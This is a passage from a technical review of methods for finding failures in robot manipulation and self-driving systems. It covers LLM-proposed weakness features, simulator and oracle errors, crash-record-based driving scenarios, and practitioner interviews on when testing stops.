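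In each round, the language model receives measurements from 15 successful and 15 failed runs, such as the number of rooms, the length of the shortest path, and how far along that path the object first becomes visible. The model proposes a weakness and writes a short Python function to measure it. One of these functions, `blind_path_ratio`, divides the distance to the point where the object becomes visible by the length of the whole path, so the ratio is 0.7 if the object appears seven metres along a ten-metre path.

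A program then calculates the feature for every recorded run and compares the agent's success rate in the third of runs with the lowest values to its rate in the third with the highest. If the rates were 80% and 45%, the feature would have a gap of 35 percentage points. WEDGE rejects features that have too small a gap, vary too little, duplicate an earlier feature, or don't improve the prediction of success.

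These checks are stricter than accepting the model's explanation, but they can still accept a useless feature by chance. The 30 runs used to suggest a feature are also in the set used to confirm it. Also, a program that tests enough useless features will eventually accept one. With 100 runs in each third and a true success rate of 60% in both, a gap of at least 14 points appears about 5% of the time. With 20 independent useless features, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is more than half. Using fresh runs for the final check would solve this.

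A gap also doesn't establish a cause. Long blind paths may be more common in large homes, where the agent might fail because it runs out of time. WEDGE can move the object or the starting point, so a tester could change the blind path within one home while keeping its length the same. If the success rate still fell, visibility would be a much more convincing explanation.

Zhang and colleagues applied WEDGE to three agents and found that they had different weaknesses. Training on homes that targeted the largest weakness worked better than training on random homes or on homes selected only for being difficult. The comparison with difficult homes matters more here because both methods used feedback about failures. It suggests that identifying what the difficult homes had in common helped. It doesn't show that a language model was needed to do this, since a program could test every ratio of two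 measurements. Twenty measurements would give only 190 ratios, not counting inversions.

WEDGE's last filter is less suitable for testing. The agent attempts each new home five times, and WEDGE keeps only homes where it succeeds two or three times. If *s* is the true success rate, the chance of keeping a home is

$$10\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

This is 62.5% when *s* is 50%, about 2% when *s* is 5%, and zero when the agent always fails. Like Q-DEG's zero rule, the filter excludes the agent's most complete failures.

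WEDGE also partly answers whether a model can propose a weakness that it has no words for. There is no common word for the share of a walk during which the destination is out of sight, but the model could define one from two measurements. It could do this only because the program recorded when the object became visible. If agents fail because of glare from polished floors and nothing measures glare, no Python function can calculate it. The model may instead propose something that tends to occur with polished floors, such as large rooms, and the data may confirm it.

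Repeated runs can at least reveal that the vocabulary is missing something. Suppose an agent fails all five runs in one home and succeeds in all five in another, although the two homes have nearly the same values for every recorded feature. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so the homes probably differ in some way that the vocabulary leaves out. A person could then compare the homes and add the missing measurement.

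## Evidence from real robots, crash records and testing practice

Most of the failures described so far happened in a program, a game or a simulator. A real robot might drop the same mug a simulated one drops, but the only direct way to find out is to run the real robot. Somebody has to reset the scene after every trial, so tests on real robots tend to be small. Q-DEG's test, for example, had 20 trials per model and task.

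### Checking a prediction on the real robot

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) presents a method meant to reduce the need for such trials. The robot runs only in ordinary conditions, and the method uses these runs to predict how well the same controller would do in unusual ones. Off-policy evaluation, an older technique, instead usually uses runs of one controller to predict how well a new one would do.

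The prediction relies on an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an observation is. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a tester records 99 observations in ordinary conditions and sorts their scores. If the threshold is the 95th lowest score, a new ordinary observation will exceed it at most 5% of the time, because its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking that includes it.

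This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch every condition in which the robot fails. An unusual scene isn't necessarily hard for the robot, either. The detector might flag a purple tablecloth that makes no difference to the robot, yet miss a mug that slips out of the gripper because its handle is turned slightly. Testers therefore still need some physical trials to learn how far they can trust such predictions.

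Researchers can also build the test scene in the real world. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used 3D-printed objects in its physical experiments. A printed object has nearly the same shape as its computer model, so if a robot grasps the object in simulation but drops the printed copy, the cause is more likely to be friction, weight or the camera image than the shape. But a printed plastic mug is lighter than a ceramic one and has a different surface, so a robot that fails with the printed mug may not fail with the ceramic one.

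In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual simulator with Google's video model Veo. Such a simulator generates the camera images that should follow from the robot's movements, so nobody has to write equations for how a towel folds. But it may show what usually happens rather than what would happen in the case being tested. For example, a model trained mostly on successful grasps could show a mug rising with the gripper when a real mug would have slipped.

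A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not another. Suppose it predicts success rates of 90%, 70%, 60% and 50% in four conditions, and the real rates are 75%, 55%, 40% and 35%. It ranks the conditions correctly, which is enough to decide what to fix first. But its predicted rates are too high by about 16 percentage points on average, so it badly underestimates how often the robot fails.

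Measuring the real rates is slow. When the true rate is near 50%, it takes 100 trials per condition to get the typical error down to five percentage points. At three minutes per trial, four conditions would take 20 hours.

Real-robot trials that rerun only predicted failures cannot show how many real failures the simulator misses. Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 20 of 100 scenes, and the real robot fails in 15 of those 20 and in ten of the other 80. The simulator has missed 40% of the real failures, and rerunning only the 20 predicted failures would reveal none of the missed ones. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's real-arm checks and most of the others described so far started from failures in simulation, so they are better evidence that some simulated failures are real than that the simulator finds most real failures.

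### Three kinds of false failure

Some simulated failures aren't the robot's fault. The simplest case is an unsolvable scene. Validity checks like LogicEnvGen's are meant to remove such scenes, but a physically possible scene can still be unfair. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, gives the example of a model that generated collisions for which the tested car was not at fault. The best evidence that a scene is solvable is that a person or another controller has solved it.

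A second kind comes from a simulator that gives different results on repeated runs. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *MANGO* when they replayed recorded demonstrations. Small variations in how objects touched sometimes changed the outcome. Replay is a useful check because it leaves out the VLA's own randomness. In another 216 runs, the simulator RoboCasa couldn't restore the recorded starting scene, so they never began.

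Testers can rerun a failed scene to rule out a glitch. If the simulator spoils 5% of good runs, the chance that it spoils three in a row is 1 in 8,000. But a robot that really fails 30% of the time also has less than a 3% chance of failing three times in a row, so a tester who keeps only the failures that happen every time will discard many real ones.

The third kind is a wrong oracle, which marks a good run as a failure. False failures matter most when the robot is good, because they make up a larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose 2% of scenes are unsolvable and the oracle wrongly fails 3% of successful runs. About 9% of the recorded failures are false if the robot really fails in 40% of the solvable scenes, but about 71% are false if it really fails in only 2%. As robots improve, developers will spend more of their time on failures that don't need a repair, unless the scenes and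 oracles improve too.

### Oracles written by AI models

MANGO writes oracles for VLAs from the instruction. In most benchmarks, the oracle checks only the final state, for example whether the bottle is in the fridge. MANGO splits the task into steps (open the fridge, pick up the bottle, place it inside, close the fridge) and writes a check for each one. It can also mark steps as unordered, so a robot that has to put away two objects may start with either.

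Valle and colleagues used one AI model to write the checks, known as oracles, another to criticise them and a third to judge the result. They produced ten sets of oracles for each of two benchmarks, and 79% of the oracles ran without errors on LIBERO_10 and 93% on RoboCasa. When a single model wrote them in one pass, only 11% ran on LIBERO_10 and 1% on RoboCasa. Many of the broken oracles passed the wrong kind of argument to the simulator, such as an object where the function needed a region of that object.

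The researchers then compared the working oracles with the benchmarks' hand-written ones in 2,814 runs. The verdicts agreed in 91% of them. That is well above the 63% that an oracle would get by calling every run a failure. The researchers inspected all 263 disagreements, and their explanations, combined with their counts for each task, give this breakdown:

| Cause of the disagreement | Generated oracle | Benchmark oracle | Runs |
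|---|---|---|---|
| The generated check had a wrong object or setting | Fail | Pass | 93 |
| An object bounced out of its container or stuck to the robot's hand | Pass | Fail | 97 |
| Other problems with simulated physics | Fail | Pass | 38 |
| The robot reached the goal by accident | Fail | Pass | 25 |
| No cause given | Fail | Pass | 10 |

(The paper's text gives 48 accidental successes, but its own counts for those tasks add up to 25.)

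About half of the disagreements were false failures of the second kind, caused by the simulator's physics. In the accidental successes, the benchmark's oracle was too lenient. In one, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, and the closing door pushed it in. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the owner, who may not mind it with a plastic bottle but would with a glass.

The generated oracle passed the runs with bounced objects because the object had been in the container at some point. Valle and colleagues argue that this was right because the bounces were unrealistic. These cases are less clear than they suggest, since the same check could pass a run in which a real robot dropped a ball into a bowl and the ball rolled out again.

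The 91% also doesn't measure how often the verdicts were correct. Both oracles rely on the simulator's functions, so an error in those functions can make both wrong. Valle and colleagues found such errors when they watched videos of failed runs to see where each one first went wrong. At first, the generated oracles identified the right step only 50% of the time. One function used an object's height above the floor as the test for lifting, so it counted objects resting on a table as lifted. After the researchers corrected this function and another that measured the distance to the robot's hand, the oracles identified the right step in 78% of the 336 runs inspected. The researchers didn't inspect the 884 runs that both oracles had passed in this way, so any shared mistakes there would have gone unnoticed.

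A real kitchen has no function that reports whether the fridge is closed, so either a person has to judge the run or a model has to do it from pictures. In one driving study in Song and colleagues' review, GPT-4V agreed with people only about 70% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model with that level of agreement would produce far more false failures than the 3% in the example above.

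### Driving tests from crash records

Another way to avoid unrealistic failures is to start from real accidents. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) builds simulated driving tests from US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports of crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems.

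They began with 2,295 crashes and dropped those whose written descriptions were redacted, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original total. Of these, 214 happened at intersections and only nine in work zones.

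Limited to 20 tests, they sorted the crashes into 20 clusters by road type, movements, work zone and wording, and made one test from each cluster. This gave rare situations a much larger share of the tests than of the crashes. Work zones made up only 4% of the crashes but three of the 20 clusters. A random draw of 20 crashes would have had a 44% chance of including no work zone.

GPT-5.2 rewrote each crash description to fit the simulator and then chose the speeds, distances and behaviour of the other car. If the first run didn't end in a collision, the model adjusted the settings once, based on how close the cars had come. The scenarios tested IDM, a simple rule-based driver that mainly keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the results are weak evidence about commercial self-driving cars.

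Four tests led to a collision on the first run, and all four contained a work zone, which the model had added by mistake in one case. The driver reacted less to small obstacles such as cones than to cars, and often hit these obstacles. In 14 of the other 16 tests, the adjustment brought the cars closer together, typically by about two thirds. Parashar and Fan also report side collisions and jerky braking while the other car was still far away. These are useful findings for 20 tests, although no other generator was given 20 tests for comparison.

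Crash records reduce one bias, because no designer or language model has to think of the situations in advance. Parashar and Fan give the example of a standard test in which one car brakes in front of another. The test varies only the two cars' speeds, so it would never have included the cones.

But the records introduce a different bias. The share of reports that involve a condition *c*, such as snow, is proportional to

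$$P(c)\times P(\text{crash}\mid c)\times P(\text{report}\mid \text{crash}, c)$$

If a company never lets its cars drive in snow, the first factor is zero and snow never appears in its reports, however badly the cars would handle it. Near misses don't appear either. Intersections account for 91% of the selected crashes, but this figure is hard to interpret because self-driving cars may spend much of their time in cities, and selecting for turns also favours intersections. The reports also don't show how often each situation occurs on the road, which a tester would need to know for importance sampling.

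The language model adds its own bias when it rewrites the reports. For one cluster, the record contained nothing useful about the crash, so the model invented a plausible one. In several of the rewritten descriptions, including the invented one, the other car accelerates and then brakes suddenly, which is a manoeuvre the simulator could produce. A tester could easily mistake this manoeuvre for a common cause of real crashes.

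Using this method for household robots would require a similar collection of accident records. EAST's list of faults, taken from published reports of unsafe robot behaviour, is a small start.

### How companies decide when to stop

None of these methods has a point at which testing is complete. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about what companies do, held with nine people who develop or test driving systems. Its lead author also led the review of 91 studies. The interviewees worked for nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and had two to 12 years of experience with autonomous driving. They included testers, engineers, a researcher and a managing director, and each interview lasted about an hour.

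The interviewees described several ways to extend a set of scenarios, such as adding recorded drives or combining real data with AI-generated scenes. But they reported no established method for judging whether the scenarios covered enough or were realistic enough. One said that critical scenarios generated by optimisers or AI models can become unrepresentative of actual driving.

In practice, they use a mixture of written requirements, coverage figures, certification tests and engineering experience to decide when to stop testing, and sometimes they stop because time or money runs out. Two described waiting until new driving data contained nothing unexpected over a set mileage. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this criterion gives no information about situations that never come up, and a car that drives the same sunny streets every day would soon meet it.

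Some of the problems they described would hardly show up in a research experiment. One tester described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that nobody can reproduce under the same conditions. The interviewees knew of no good general solution. Another tester said a driving model may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer, so tests of the original don't fully apply to the car. A third had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions.

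A larger questionnaire had similar findings. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues (not the VLAMotor team) sent 5,200 emails and received 206 responses. Many were incomplete, leaving 100 usable ones, 59% of them from people at research institutes. The needs they reported included more varied rare cases, a smaller gap between simulation and reality, more comprehensive test criteria and better test cases from language models. People with strong views about testing were probably more likely to finish all 107 questions, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to represent the whole industry.

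### Lack of diversity in published studies

Song and colleagues' review lists 27 limitations of generative models in driving tests. One is a lack of diversity, which the review lists as a limitation of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In these older models, one network generates examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One GAN kept generating similar pedestrian crossings because a few convincing patterns were enough to fool the second network. Another turned different ordinary images into the same rare case.

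The closest limitation the review lists for language models is a bias towards common patterns, which it takes from a single study. That study found that language models are poor at making the small numerical changes a tester needs to explore scenes close to a failure. Its method therefore switches between the language model and random changes, depending on how close a scene is to a known critical one. The review lists a limitation only if somebody reported or discussed it, so its list isn't evidence that language models produce more varied output than GANs. The measurements of repeated digits and lighthouse keepers are much better evidence on that question.

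The review also gives an example of how asking for rare conditions can reduce realism. As the prompts for one image generator became more unusual, it produced tornadoes on top of cars and extraterrestrials crossing the road. A realism filter would remove these images, but it might also remove an image of a real hurricane.

More of the 91 studies measured realism than any other quality, and relatively few used a simulator in their evaluation. Many therefore describe what the generated scenes look like without showing how a driving system behaves in them. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, report that the earlier reviews they examined all cited the lack of standard measures of scenario quality as a problem. This fits the interviews, since researchers can't agree on what makes a good set of scenarios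 and companies have no established way to tell when they have one.

### Interviews and experiments

Only interviews could have shown that companies rely partly on experience to decide when to stop testing, or that a missing log can delay a diagnosis. An experiment measures the effects of what its designers chose to vary, and few would think to vary access to data across borders. Interviews can also reveal problems that nobody has reproduced, which an experiment cannot include.

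The interviews are weaker evidence of how common something is. If 30% of companies had a reliable way to tell when coverage is sufficient, there would be only a 4% chance that nine randomly chosen companies all lacked one. If 10% had one, the chance would be 39%. The nine also weren't chosen at random, since the researchers found seven of them through their own contacts. And because the interviews were open-ended, someone could have had a method and not mentioned it, or not been free to discuss it.

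Interviews also can't show whether a generator works. A tester may believe that AI-generated scenes have made a car safer, but without comparing them with random scenes at equal testing effort, the tester can't know whether random scenes would have done the same. The experiments with planted faults and equal testing effort can answer that question, but only for the faults and scenes they included.
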